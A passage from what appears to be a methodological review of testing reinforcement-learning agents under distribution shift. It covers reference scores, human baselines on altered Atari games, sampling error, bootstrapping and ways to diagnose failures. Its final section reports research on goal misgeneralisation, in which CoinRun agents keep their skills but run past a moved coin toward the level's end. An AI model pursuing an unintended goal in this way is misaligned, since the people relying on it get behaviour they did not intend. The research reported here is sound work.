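| Known maximum or hand-written program | Little, if the task has simple rules | The tester understands the task well enough |
| People | Recruitment, practice time and many trials | The change affects people as it affects a skilled agent |
| Planner | A simulator and computation at every step | The search is thorough, and its inside knowledge is fair |
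| Agent trained on the shifted distribution | At least one training run per shift | Training succeeded |

Every reference score except a calculated maximum is only a lower bound on the achievable score. A high reference score shows that the test is playable, so an agent that scores far below it has a weak policy for that test. If the reference score is low, the test may be hard or the reference may be poor. Both cases occurred in the Amidar experiment by Witty and colleagues. Specially trained agents showed that two kinds of altered board were playable, but on boards with fewer enemies the agents were probably trained too poorly for their scores to be informative.

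A reference agent trained on the changed conditions also needs to be tested on new instances, because memorisation can inflate its score on the instances it trained on. Even on new instances, it has experience of the changed conditions that the agent under test lacks. If the agent under test scores lower, the cause may be missing information that no policy could have guessed.

Absolute comparisons with human play depend heavily on which people set the scale. In Amidar, the PPO agents that Blüml and colleagues trained scored 1,052. If random play is 0% and a professional games tester's score (7,128) is 100%, the agents reach 15%. They reach 930% if 100% is instead the average score of the ordinary players in the same study (115). *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar contrast across many Atari games for an agent called LBC, which averages 11,236% on a scale set by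 people with two hours of play but 76.67% on one set by human world records.

The reference player's skill matters less when comparing training with testing, because the skill ratio depends only on how much the reference's margin changes between the two. A mediocre player is good enough if the margins of mediocre and skilled players change in the same proportion. They may not, since a change such as removing enemies helps a beginner who keeps dying far more than an expert who already avoids them.

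To show whether a changed game is harder, a reference player must play the changed version as well as the original. Blüml and colleagues compare agents with professional testers on both original and altered games, but the testers' scores come only from the originals. Those scores put different games on a common scale but cannot show whether a variation is harder. To assess that, the researchers use scores from ordinary players, who played both versions.

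### The memory-task suite

Arbitrary Visuomotor Mapping is one of 13 tasks in the suite by Faulkner and colleagues. Four of the tasks take place in a simulated psychology laboratory. In another four, the agent must spot a difference between two rooms, and in four more it must find its way to a goal. In the remaining task, the agent infers an order among objects after seeing them in pairs.

Each task has a scale, such as the length of a delay or the size of an arena, and a set of stimuli, such as colours or pictures. During training, the environment switches at random between a small and a large scale. The two held-out levels use new stimuli, one at a medium scale and the other at an extra-large scale. In the simplest room task, for instance, the agent waits 0 or 10 seconds between rooms in training, 5 seconds at the medium level and 15 seconds at the extra-large level.

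Faulkner and colleagues call the medium level "interpolate", but its new stimuli make it an extrapolation test in the sense used here. In Arbitrary Visuomotor Mapping, the scale is also outside the trained range. The paper lists 50 trials for both small and large but 40 for "interpolate", and the training returns of exactly 50 are consistent with the 50-trial settings.

Averaged over the suite, the main agent's human-normalised score was 92.9% in training, 56.2% at the medium level and 52.6% at the extra-large level. About nine tenths of the total fall had occurred by the medium level. For the other eight agents, that share ranged from 77% to 100%.

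New stimuli are an obvious possible cause of the lower scores, since both held-out levels have them and the medium scale should be fairly familiar. Going from medium to extra-large, with the same new stimuli, lowered the main agent's average by only 3.6 points, less than the standard error of either average. A test with new stimuli at the small and large scales would have isolated their effect. Faulkner and colleagues left those combinations out because they saw no clear way to interpret them in terms of generalisation.

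Results on the individual tasks suggest that "new stimuli" covers changes of very different severity. New pictures hardly affected the main agent in Arbitrary Visuomotor Mapping. In the navigation tasks, the new stimulus is a new region for the goal. Three of them place the goal in the northwest or southeast quadrant during training and in the other two quadrants during testing. When the goal was invisible and set among buildings, the main agent's reference score dropped from 180% to 16% at the medium level. An agent that had learned to search only the two familiar quadrants would fail in this way, although the experiment does not test that explanation directly.

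The researchers' choice of training score slightly exaggerates the fall. They used the highest rolling average that each run reached on the training level, and the held-out scores from the same moment. Selecting for the peak on the training level favours the training score.

The suite averages are also hard to reproduce. Averaging the 13 task scores calculated from the published returns gives about 129%, 60% and 57% for the main agent. Capping each task score at 100% gives 88%, 58% and 54%. Neither set matches the published averages. The total fall ranges from 34 to 71 points, depending on how scores above human level are treated, but in every version most of it occurs by the medium level.

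### A shrinking and unreliable ceiling

In the hardest navigation task, Invisible Goal Empty Arena, the agent has 200 seconds to find an unmarked spot in an open square, with only the sky to orient itself by. Each time it succeeds, it reappears at a random point and has to find the same spot again. The training arenas measure 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 units, and the held-out arenas measure 15 by 15 and 25 by 25. The ± figures are standard errors.

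| | Training | Medium | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Human | 4.90 ± 1.32 | 1.70 ± 0.67 | 0.30 ± 0.30 |
| Main agent | 13.04 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Reference score | 271% | 5% | 15% |

The human return fell by 94% from training to the extra-large arena. A larger arena takes longer to search and cross, so a player can earn less in 200 seconds. The agent's return fell by over 99%. These figures give a room ratio and a skill ratio of about 1/18 each, so the harder test and the weaker policy contributed about equally, in proportional terms, to the agent's loss.

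That result depends on a human score that Faulkner and colleagues estimated from only ten trials per level on this task. The human average of 0.30, with a standard error of 0.30, is consistent with someone reaching the goal three times in one trial and never in the other nine. If the human average were one standard error higher, the agent's reference score would drop from 15% to 7%. If the human average were one standard error lower, it would be zero, which is below the random agent's score, and better agents would then get lower normalised scores.

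The apparent recovery from 5% to 15% therefore comes only from the shrinking denominator, because the agent's return fell between those two levels. In training, the agent also scored far above people, so the human return was not a ceiling on this task. A planner that knows where the goal is could give a steadier estimate of how many trips fit into 200 seconds, although it would not have to search for it.

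The human scores show that average performance on small and large arenas need not equal performance on medium ones. In a maze task from the same suite, people averaged 364 points in small mazes and 104 in large ones, a mean of 234, but only 198 in medium mazes. A fall of 15% at the medium level would therefore not be evidence that an agent's policy is weaker there. The main agent's score fell from 546 to 41, which is far too much for this effect to explain.

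### Hidden rules in a cellular automaton

Even a reference agent that knows the task perfectly can be hard to interpret. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) builds a benchmark around a row of 32 cells, each black or white. At each step, the agent flips one cell, then all cells update together by a fixed rule. A cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which gives eight possible patterns and 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The agent sees the cells but not the rule, and it has 32 steps to turn the whole row white.

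The rule stays fixed during an episode. The test uses 30 rules that never occur in training, while the goal, observations and actions stay the same. Pan selected rules to cover a wide range of behaviour, so the test set includes 22 chaotic rules, which produce irregular patterns. Such a test can easily be harder than training, whatever the agent has learned.

As a reference, Pan used a planner that knows the rule. At every step, it simulates 512 random sequences of eight actions and takes the first action of the best sequence. It succeeded in 18.7% of episodes. In a separate run with one episode per test rule, it succeeded on one of two stable rules, one of six periodic rules and none of the 22 chaotic rules.

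| | Training rules | Test rules | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with data augmentation | 8.2% | 5.6% | 32% |
| Controller that infers the rule | 27.3% | 20.2% | 26% |

The first agent is a deep Q-network that also trains on randomly altered copies of its observations. The second keeps a list of candidate rules, updates the probability of each after every step, and chooses actions that bring the row closer to white or help identify the rule.

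The planner's results don't show how much of these falls is due to difficulty, because Pan gives only its overall success rate, not separate rates for training and test rules. The controller's results are more informative, depending on which rules were on its list. Pan tried both the training rules alone and the full set, but does not specify which list produced these figures. If it was the full set, no test rule would be unfamiliar to the controller, and its 26% fall would come from rules that are harder to identify or control. DQN's success rate is 30% of the controller's in training and 28% on the test, so nearly all of DQN's fall would also be due to difficulty, and its main problem would be that it learned too little in training. If the list held only the training rules, the controller also faced unfamiliar rules, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that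 of unfamiliarity.

Pan does not report a random agent's success rate, which is unlikely to be zero. Under rule 0, every cell turns white at the first update, so any action succeeds. If rule 0 were one of the 30 test rules, it would by itself give a random agent a success rate of 3.3%. If a random agent succeeded in 3% of episodes on both sets of rules, the normalised fall would be 50% for DQN and 29% for the controller, a much clearer difference than 32% against 26%.

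The controller also beat the planner on the test rules, although the planner knew the rule and the controller had to infer it. This is possible because the planner tries only 512 of about 1.1 trillion possible eight-action sequences. Pan therefore describes the planner as a reference with a limited budget, not an upper bound.

In a smaller version of the task, with 16 cells and 16 steps, Pan found that every rule was solvable, but the planner succeeded in only 10% and 5% of episodes on two chaotic rules. An agent trained separately on each of those rules, with a network that infers the task from recent experience, reached 95% and 94%, so the planner's low scores reflected a weak search. Rule 204 leaves every cell unchanged, so it can be solved by flipping the black cells one at a time. The planner always succeeded on this rule, but the augmented DQN scored 0% even when it trained on that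 rule alone. A tester who used only DQN or only the planner as a reference might therefore have dismissed solvable rules as too hard.

### Games that become easier

Testers can also choose changes that should make the task easier. The room ratio is then at least 1, so the share of its margin that an agent keeps is an upper limit on its skill ratio. If the agent still loses most of its margin, difficulty cannot be the reason. This approach requires good evidence that the game did not get harder, but not a precise reference score.

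Blüml and colleagues applied this idea to the altered Atari games introduced earlier, comparing agents with people on 15 games and one variation of each. Their final data covered 128 people, each assigned to one game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. The agents had trained only on the originals, for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames per second.

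People scored higher on 13 of the 15 variations. PPO and IMPALA, which has a deeper network, did far worse on most of them. Each cell below gives the score on the original game and then on the variation.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 0 → 0.5 |
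| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 71 → 8 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 70 → 0 |
| BankHeist: two extra police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 13 → 0 |
| MsPacman: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 244 → 202 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road, and stopping the cars removes almost all of the challenge. When the cars were stopped, people doubled their score, but PPO's score fell by three quarters. PPO evidently had not learned to walk forward when nothing is in the way.

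The last two rows are weaker evidence because people also scored lower. Their margin over the random agent fell by 5% in BankHeist and 37% in MsPacman, compared with 100% and 98% for PPO. The new maze may therefore be harder, but by much less than PPO's fall suggests. Blüml and colleagues also mention fatigue and routes memorised in the first maze as possible reasons for the human decline.

Asterix shows why the human scores are useful even when an agent's return rises. In the variation, the player controls a different character, Obelix, and much higher scores are possible. The human score rose from 1,358 to 20,384, and the random agent's from 219 to 2,063. C51's return rose from 7,766 to 81,812, but its reference score fell from 663% to 435%. The deep Q-network's return fell by 63%, from 10,212 to 3,812, while its reference score fell from 878% to 10%.

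### Objections to the human comparison

A change that is easy for people may not be easy for an agent that has only seen one game, because people already know things such as that a parked car will not run them over. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) tested how much such knowledge helps by replacing the objects in a simple game with blocks of uniform colour. People took longer to finish, and longer still when the objects swapped appearances, which made familiar images misleading. The participants in the Atari study may also have had direct help, since its example instruction page describes the Freeway variation with the sentence "All cars are stopped."

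This objection limits what we can conclude about why agents fail, but it does not show that the variations are harder. Where people far outscored the agents, more reward was clearly available. In Freeway, IMPALA matched people on the variation after training only on the original game, so the evidence there does not depend on human knowledge. On the variations of seven other games, including Asterix, Breakout and Pong, at least one agent that learned from images outscored people. But no such agent came close to people in Kangaroo, Frostbite, Seaquest or BankHeist, so the evidence for those games still comes from the human scores. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 variations. Agents that apply decision trees to a list of the objects on screen lost less than 30% on nine games, but that list already contains some human knowledge.

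Everyone played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes with the original, so some of the improvement may come from practice. A second group that played the original again in the final 15 minutes would have shown how much practice contributed. Practice alone seems unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in Kangaroo, but it could explain small gains such as the one from −15 to −12 in Pong.

Some variations also remove a source of points. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the young kangaroo. The variation has no monkeys, so PPO's original score of 13,525 may be impossible to match. Beginners averaged 2,431 on the variation and PPO scored 0, which shows that PPO's policy was poor, but part of its 13,525-point drop may be due to the missing monkeys.

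Finally, Blüml and colleagues selected 15 variations where most agents had scored lower and where they expected people to do at least as well as before. Because this is not a random sample, the results are good evidence that agents can fail on easier games but give a poor estimate of how often they do.

Researchers still use these variations. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains agents on 13 original Atari games and then tests them on altered versions. *JAXtari* (2026) provides editable Atari-style games that run on the same fast processors as neural networks, which makes it easier to combine changes and test them at scale. This speed could also make it more practical to train reference agents on specific variations. In the Kangaroo variation, the score of an agent trained without monkeys could show how many points are still available to a skilled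 player, which the beginners' average cannot show.

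## Sampling error and the comparison of agents

Every average return comes from a limited number of training runs, test instances and episodes. Repeating the whole experiment would give different returns and a different fall, so anyone comparing two agents or training methods needs to estimate how much the result could change.

### Runs, instances and episodes

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an agent from the algorithm that produces it, much as a biologist distinguishes one rat from its subspecies. Two runs of the same algorithm start from different random weights and collect different experience, so they produce agents of different ability. Testing one agent on more instances gives a better estimate of that agent's ability, but no information about how much an agent from another run will differ from it.

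Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured each source of variation separately. In one part of the study, 30 runs of a small network without memory learned to pick up a red ball in a grid world. Each resulting agent then played the same 64 test maps three times, choosing its actions partly at random. The variance of success in a single episode had four parts:

| Source | Variance |
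|---|---|
| Differences between runs | 0.0032 |
| Differences in difficulty between maps | 0.0911 |
| Maps that suit some runs better than others | 0.0184 |
| Chance within an episode | 0.1313 |

With R runs, I instances that all runs share, and E episodes per instance for each run, the variance of the average is:

V_run/R + V_run×instance/(R × I) + V_episode/(R × I × E) + V_instance/I

The last term drops out when a tester compares methods on one fixed set of instances, because both methods face the same easy and hard ones. It returns when the claim is about new instances. Putting the four variances into the formula, with one episode per instance, gives these standard errors in percentage points:

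| Runs | Instances | Error on this fixed set | Error for new instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

On the fixed set, using four times as many runs halves the error, while using ten times as many instances barely reduces it. With five runs, no number of instances can bring the error below 2.5 points. For a claim about new instances, the extra instances help more than the extra runs. Reveron-Fonseca found that 64 test maps were too few to estimate this network's success on new maps to within 5 points, however many runs were used.

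Instances also matter more than runs when the claim is about one particular agent, such as a saved policy that a company is about to install on a robot. Differences between runs are then irrelevant, so 100 test scenes can be informative even though only one run produced the agent.

A common mistake is to treat 5 runs on 100 instances as 500 independent results. In the example, this would give a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 3.1 or 4.3. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) warns that this underestimates uncertainty because all results from one run share the same trained network.

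The choice of analysis can change a conclusion. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of representation learning outside reinforcement learning, reports a difference of 0.0037 between two conditions. The 95% interval for this difference excluded zero when the analysis averaged over training runs first (0.0004 to 0.0075), but included zero when it used hierarchical resampling (−0.0031 to 0.0128). The study therefore treats the difference as a null result.

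### The error of a normalised fall

Let m be the trained agent's margin over the random agent in training, and k the share of that margin it keeps on the test, so that the normalised fall is 1 − k. Let s_train and s_test be the standard errors of the two average returns. If these errors are independent and small compared with m, and the random agent's return is known exactly, then:

standard error of the fall ≈ √(s_test² + k² × s_train²) / m

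Suppose the training return is 10 with a standard error of 0.5, the test return is 6 with a standard error of 0.8, and the random agent's return is 2. The margin over the random agent is 8 in training and 4 on the test, so k is 0.5 and the fall is 50%.

standard error = √(0.8² + 0.5² × 0.5²) / 8 = √0.7025 / 8 ≈ 0.105

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 21 points either way.

If the returns are instead 4 and 3, with the same errors and the same random agent, the margins are 2 and 1. The fall is again 50%, but its standard error is √0.7025 / 2 ≈ 0.419. The interval extends about 82 points either way, from −32% to 132%, so the agent may have improved on the test or become worse than random.

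The approximation is poor when the margin is this small. Fieller's method, which allows for error in the denominator, gives 29% to 70% in the first case and −61% to 130% in the second. If the random agent's return is also an estimate, the formula needs the extra term (1 − k)² × s_random² under the square root.

The independence assumption would hold if different groups of agents produced the training and test returns. Testers usually measure both returns on the same agents, and an agent that learned well tends to score higher on both. If the errors have correlation ρ, the tester subtracts 2 × k × ρ × s_train × s_test under the square root. With a correlation of 0.8, the intervals shrink from 21 to 15 points and from 82 to 61. A negative correlation would widen them, for example if the agents that fit the training scenes best did worst elsewhere. Readers can make this correction only if the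 report lists each run's training and test returns together.

Pairing runs of two different methods by their random seed is less reliable. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) takes the difference between variants seed by seed, using 50 seeds. But the same seed need not raise or lower the results of two different networks together. Reveron-Fonseca paired the small network with one that had memory, and success varied between runs with standard deviations of 8.2 and 8.7 points. The published interval implies that the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 12 points, as they would if the runs were unrelated.

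The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small for a few runs, because the standard error is itself uncertain. Student's t-distribution gives 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. With five runs, the 21 points in the first example become 29.

### Bootstrapping over runs and instances

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, which avoids the need for an error formula. For a normalised fall, the procedure is:

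1. Draw as many runs as the experiment had, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep each run's training and test results together.
2. If the claim extends to new instances, also draw instances with replacement from each set, using the same draw for every run and for the random agent.
3. Calculate the average returns and then the fall.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the falls.

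Small samples limit this method. Three runs allow only ten different combinations in step 1. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs but good from about ten. They averaged over 26 Atari games and resampled the runs separately within each game, so even three runs per game gave them 78 scores, whereas a tester with a single task would have only three.

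In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) needed between 10 and 100 runs per algorithm and environment to get reliable intervals, depending on how they weighted the environments. They required the intervals for all the algorithms to be correct at once, which is stricter than requiring each to be correct separately.

The bootstrap also cannot account for a kind of failure that is absent from the sample. Patterson and colleagues describe a task in which about 5% of deep Q-network runs perform very badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these failures. When that happened in their example, the bootstrap interval was too optimistic and missed the true average. About 20 runs were enough for the bootstrap to reflect the variation.

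### The interquartile mean and performance profiles

Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarising results with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It works best across many tasks, where a very high score on one task can dominate an ordinary mean. It also needs far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

The interquartile mean is riskier when the scores all come from runs on one task. Suppose eight runs score 0.04, 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.86 on a test with distractors. The mean is 0.70, but the interquartile mean is 0.79 because it leaves out the one agent in eight that collapsed. Patterson and colleagues object to this use because rare disasters are part of how an algorithm behaves.

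A performance profile keeps this information by showing, for every possible score, the share of runs that scored higher. In the example, seven of the eight runs scored above 0.5 and four scored above 0.79. Plotting the training and test profiles together shows whether all agents lost a little or a few lost nearly everything, which a single percentage cannot show.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the probability that a run of one method beats a run of another on a randomly chosen task. They checked published claims of improvement on Procgen and found that several of these probabilities were only 50% to 70%. This measure ignores the size of the improvement, so it should be reported alongside the returns.

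### A protocol from 2026

The evaluation by Benad and colleagues, which uses three separate sets of 20 contexts, is a good model for a test with controllable factors. In their version of Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, the pole's length is between 0.3 and 0.85 in training. Contexts outside that range use lengths of 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.85 to 2.0.

Each agent plays 10 episodes per context, and there are usually 10 training runs. The 200 episodes in each set are averaged, so every run contributes one return per set. Results are reported as interquartile means with confidence intervals across environments, and also for individual contexts. Returns are scaled between fixed bounds, and the lower bound is 0 in every environment, so a tester who wants the normalised fall also needs to run a random agent.

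Twenty contexts per test set is few for claims about new contexts. If contexts varied as much as the maps in the grid-world study, and all runs shared the same 20, the standard error would be 2.2 points for those 20 but 7.1 points for new contexts. Playing 200 contexts once each would take the same number of episodes and reduce these errors to 2.0 and 2.9 points. Repeated episodes are still useful for measuring random variation within a context, but a few contexts are enough for that. Drawing new training contexts for each run would show how much the results depend on which 20 the agents trained on.

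### Ranking by fall or by test return

Even exact percentages can rank agents wrongly. In this invented example, the random agent's return is 2 throughout:

| Agent | Training return | Return on shifted test | Absolute fall | Normalised fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7 | 5 | 50% |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| C | 22 | 17 | 5 | 25% |

Ranking agents by normalised fall is certain to match ranking them by test return only if they all had the same training margin. Agent A loses twice as large a share of its margin as B but still scores higher on the shifted test. A and C lose the same number of points, but A's percentage fall is twice as large because its training margin is half as large. B and C have the same percentage fall, although C scores more than three times as much on the shifted test.

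Anyone choosing an agent for conditions like those of the test should therefore compare test returns. Test return is also easier to estimate than the percentage when the training margin is small. In the two worked examples above, the test returns of 6 and 3 both have intervals of about 1.6 points either way, even though the second percentage is almost useless.

The gap between training and test return is more useful for deciding what to improve. If two agents score 5 on the test but one scored 12 in training and the other 6, the first can do much better under familiar conditions, so its developer should look at what the shift disrupted. The second may need to learn the task better first. Kirk and colleagues also suggest using the gap to break ties between methods with very similar test returns.

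Pairing can make the absolute gap more precise than the test return, because some of the differences between runs cancel out. For example, if the training and test returns have standard errors of 0.5 and 0.8 and a correlation of 0.8, the gap has a standard error of 0.5. A report should therefore give the training return, test return and gap, each with an interval, and add the normalised fall if the training margin is large enough.

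### What five runs can support

Salter and colleagues report falls of 11% for the full method and 15% for the version without shared experience, each based on five runs. They plot two standard deviations around each average return but give no intervals for the falls.

We can still work out how consistent the runs would have to be. Suppose the fall varies between runs with the same standard deviation s for both versions, and the variation is roughly normal. With five runs each, the 95% interval for the difference is 2.31 × s × √(2/5), or about 1.46 × s, either way. The last column shows the largest s for which this interval would exclude zero:

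| Version compared with the full method | Difference in fall | Largest s |
|---|---|---|
| No shared experience | 4 points | 2.7 points |
| Mask hides only the background | 16 points | 11 points |
| Asymmetric baseline | 31 points | 21 points |

The 31-point difference would be convincing even if the runs varied a great deal. The 4-point difference would be convincing only if the falls varied by less than 3 points from run to run, which would be unusually consistent. With 20 runs per version, as Pan used for each method in TAPE, the falls could vary by up to about 6 points and the 4-point difference would still be convincing.

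Results from other tasks suggest that such consistency is rare. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained agents on eight simulated control tasks and found that with five runs, the 95% interval extended on average 22% of the mean on either side of it. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with 3 runs than with 20, because the first three happened to give similar results and the next 17 did not. A small spread among five runs is therefore weak evidence that a method is consistent.

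The number of runs needed rises with the square of the precision required. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) brought this point to deep reinforcement learning through power analysis. To detect a true difference d four times out of five, each method needs about 15.7 × s²/d² runs, where s is the standard deviation across runs. If the falls have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a difference of 4 points takes about 25 runs per method. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives similar figures for its own reinforcement learning experiments, with 16 runs per method to detect a gain of 5 percentage points and about 100 to detect a gain of 2.

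*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* points out that even if the five runs were paired, a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test could not give a p-value below 0.05. The smallest possible value, which occurs when every pair favours the same method, is 2/32, or about 0.06.

The five runs are therefore good evidence that the full method lost less of its margin than the asymmetric baseline, and weaker evidence that hiding distractors helped more than hiding the background alone. We cannot tell from them whether sharing experience reduced the fall, and the small difference between 11% and 15% is not evidence that sharing had no effect.

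## Finding the cause of a large fall

Once the tester has ruled out sampling error and a harder test as explanations for a fall, they have to find out what the agent is doing differently. The average return is of little help here. A normalised fall of 42%, like that of the asymmetric baseline in the robot-arm study by Salter and colleagues, could mean that the agent did somewhat worse on every scene, or that it failed completely on 42% of scenes and did as well as before on the rest.

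### What an average return hides

Take an invented arm agent that gets a return of 4 on every training scene, made up of the bonus of 5 for reaching the diamond and 1 point of distance penalties. A random agent never reaches the diamond and gets −6. A fall of 42% lowers the trained agent's average to −0.2, which can happen in very different ways:

| | Returns on 100 test scenes | Average | Scenes where the hand reaches the diamond |
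|---|---|---|---|
| Every scene goes worse | −0.2 on all 100 | −0.2 | 100 |
| Some scenes fail outright | 4 on 58 and −6 on 42 | −0.2 | 58 |

In the first row, the hand always arrives but takes a poor route, so its penalties rise from 1 to 5.2. The developer should look at how the arm moves. In the second row, the developer should look for something the 42 failed scenes have in common.

The success rate distinguishes these two cases, and a scatter plot also shows mixtures of them. Each point is a scene, with its return without the extra distractors on the horizontal axis and its return with them on the vertical axis. If the agent does worse in every scene, all the points lie a similar distance below the diagonal. If it fails outright in some scenes, most points stay on the diagonal and the rest form a separate cluster far below it.

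When chance affects the outcome, one episode per scene is not enough to tell which scenes the agent can reliably solve. A success rate of 58% on 100 scenes could mean that the agent has a 58% chance on every scene, or that it always solves 58 scenes and never solves the other 42. Playing each scene twice distinguishes these cases. In the first case, about 49 scenes would give one success and one failure (2 × 0.58 × 0.42 ≈ 0.49), and in the second case none would.

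The tester also needs to record how the agent fails. The hand might go to a distractor, stop between two objects, get stuck against something or run out of time on the way to the diamond. A simulator can record most of this from the hand's final position and any collisions.

### Interventions that separate the causes

Several causes can produce the same failure. To tell them apart, the tester changes one thing and checks whether performance recovers or breaks down as it would if the suspected cause were the real one.

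| Possible cause | Intervention | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Keep the extra objects in the simulation but leave them out of the agent's image | Return recovers |
| Changed dynamics | Keep the extra objects in the image but remove their physical bodies | Return recovers |
| Insufficient memory | Keep the information the agent must remember on screen | Return recovers |
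| States never visited | Start the agent from an unusual position in a training instance | Return falls without any other change |
| Pursuit of a different goal | Put the intended target and the suspected one in different places, both within easy reach | The agent reliably goes to the suspected one |

Leaving the extra objects out of the image tests for misperception in an agent trained on images. The agent still receives an accurate view of everything that matters to the task, in the format used in training. Supplying the true state would be the most direct test, but such an agent cannot take a list of coordinates as input.

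Removing objects one at a time can show which one misleads the agent. But if either of two objects is enough to mislead it, removing just one changes nothing, so the tester should also try removing pairs.

An intervention can change more than the tester intends. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call this a "fat-hand" intervention and give the example of teleporting an agent to a new position. In the arm task, a new starting pose also changes the distance to the diamond and may hide part of the scene. Similarly, covering a distractor with a grey box adds an unfamiliar object to the scene. Re-rendering the scene without the distractor avoids this.

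### The moved coin

An agent can also fail a shifted test without losing any skill. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun for 200 million steps. As in the standard game, the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, they moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach.

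The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but acts as if maximising a different reward. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour, without implying anything about what the agent wants.

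The ordinary test on unseen levels could not have revealed this, since the coin is at the right-hand end there too. Return on the moved-coin levels is not enough either, because an agent scores 0 whether it falls into the first pit or crosses the whole level skilfully and misses the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted the two outcomes separately, measuring capability failures on the training distribution and, on the moved-coin levels, how often agents reached the end without the coin. Recording both outcomes on the moved-coin levels would have allowed a more direct comparison.

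Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it, and higher percentages helped more. These levels required much the same running and jumping as the original ones, so the original agents probably didn't miss the coin for lack of skill.

The agents had clearly not learned to reach the coin, but their behaviour fitted both "move right" and "go to the end wall". To decide between these, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which supports "move right".

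PPO also trains a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the policy carried on through it. A tester who inferred the policy's goal from the critic would have described it wrongly.

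Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares the probability of an agent's path under a mixture of policies that head for some goal with its probability under a mixture of policies that only react to what is in front of them. On artificial paths in a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path imitating a capability failure. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so counting outcomes is more practical.

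### Replications and disagreements

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* with a different algorithm, 10 training runs and 1,000 test episodes. Their agent had a memory, unlike the original one, and trained on levels drawn from almost 100 million. It still ran past the coin, so neither a lack of memory nor a shortage of ordinary levels explains the failure. When the coin's position varied within the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to collect it anywhere.

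A little variety in training is not always enough to stop an agent from relying on the wrong cue. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with cheese in the top right corner, and in testing the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training helped, but agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

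The studies disagree slightly about whether the coin influenced the agents. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it by chance, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this estimate, even when every training level had the coin at the end. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to their original agent and found almost no change in reward.

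Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with moved coins. It collected the coin on 59.13% of them, but a blind policy that only moved and jumped to the right collected it on 55.50%, so the agent's score alone is not good evidence of partial success. The difference is too large to be chance if both played the same number of levels, but it may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Comparing the same agent with the coin visible and invisible is a cleaner test because its other skills stay the same.

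Armstrong and colleagues also show the agent jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. This is weaker evidence than the agent running past the coin, because the agent had never been at the wall without a coin during training and might not have learned how to turn back.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats the question as one about intention. If an agent intends to get the coin, its behaviour should change when the coin is guaranteed or placed directly in front of it. The standard agent fails this test, but one trained with coins in varied places passes.

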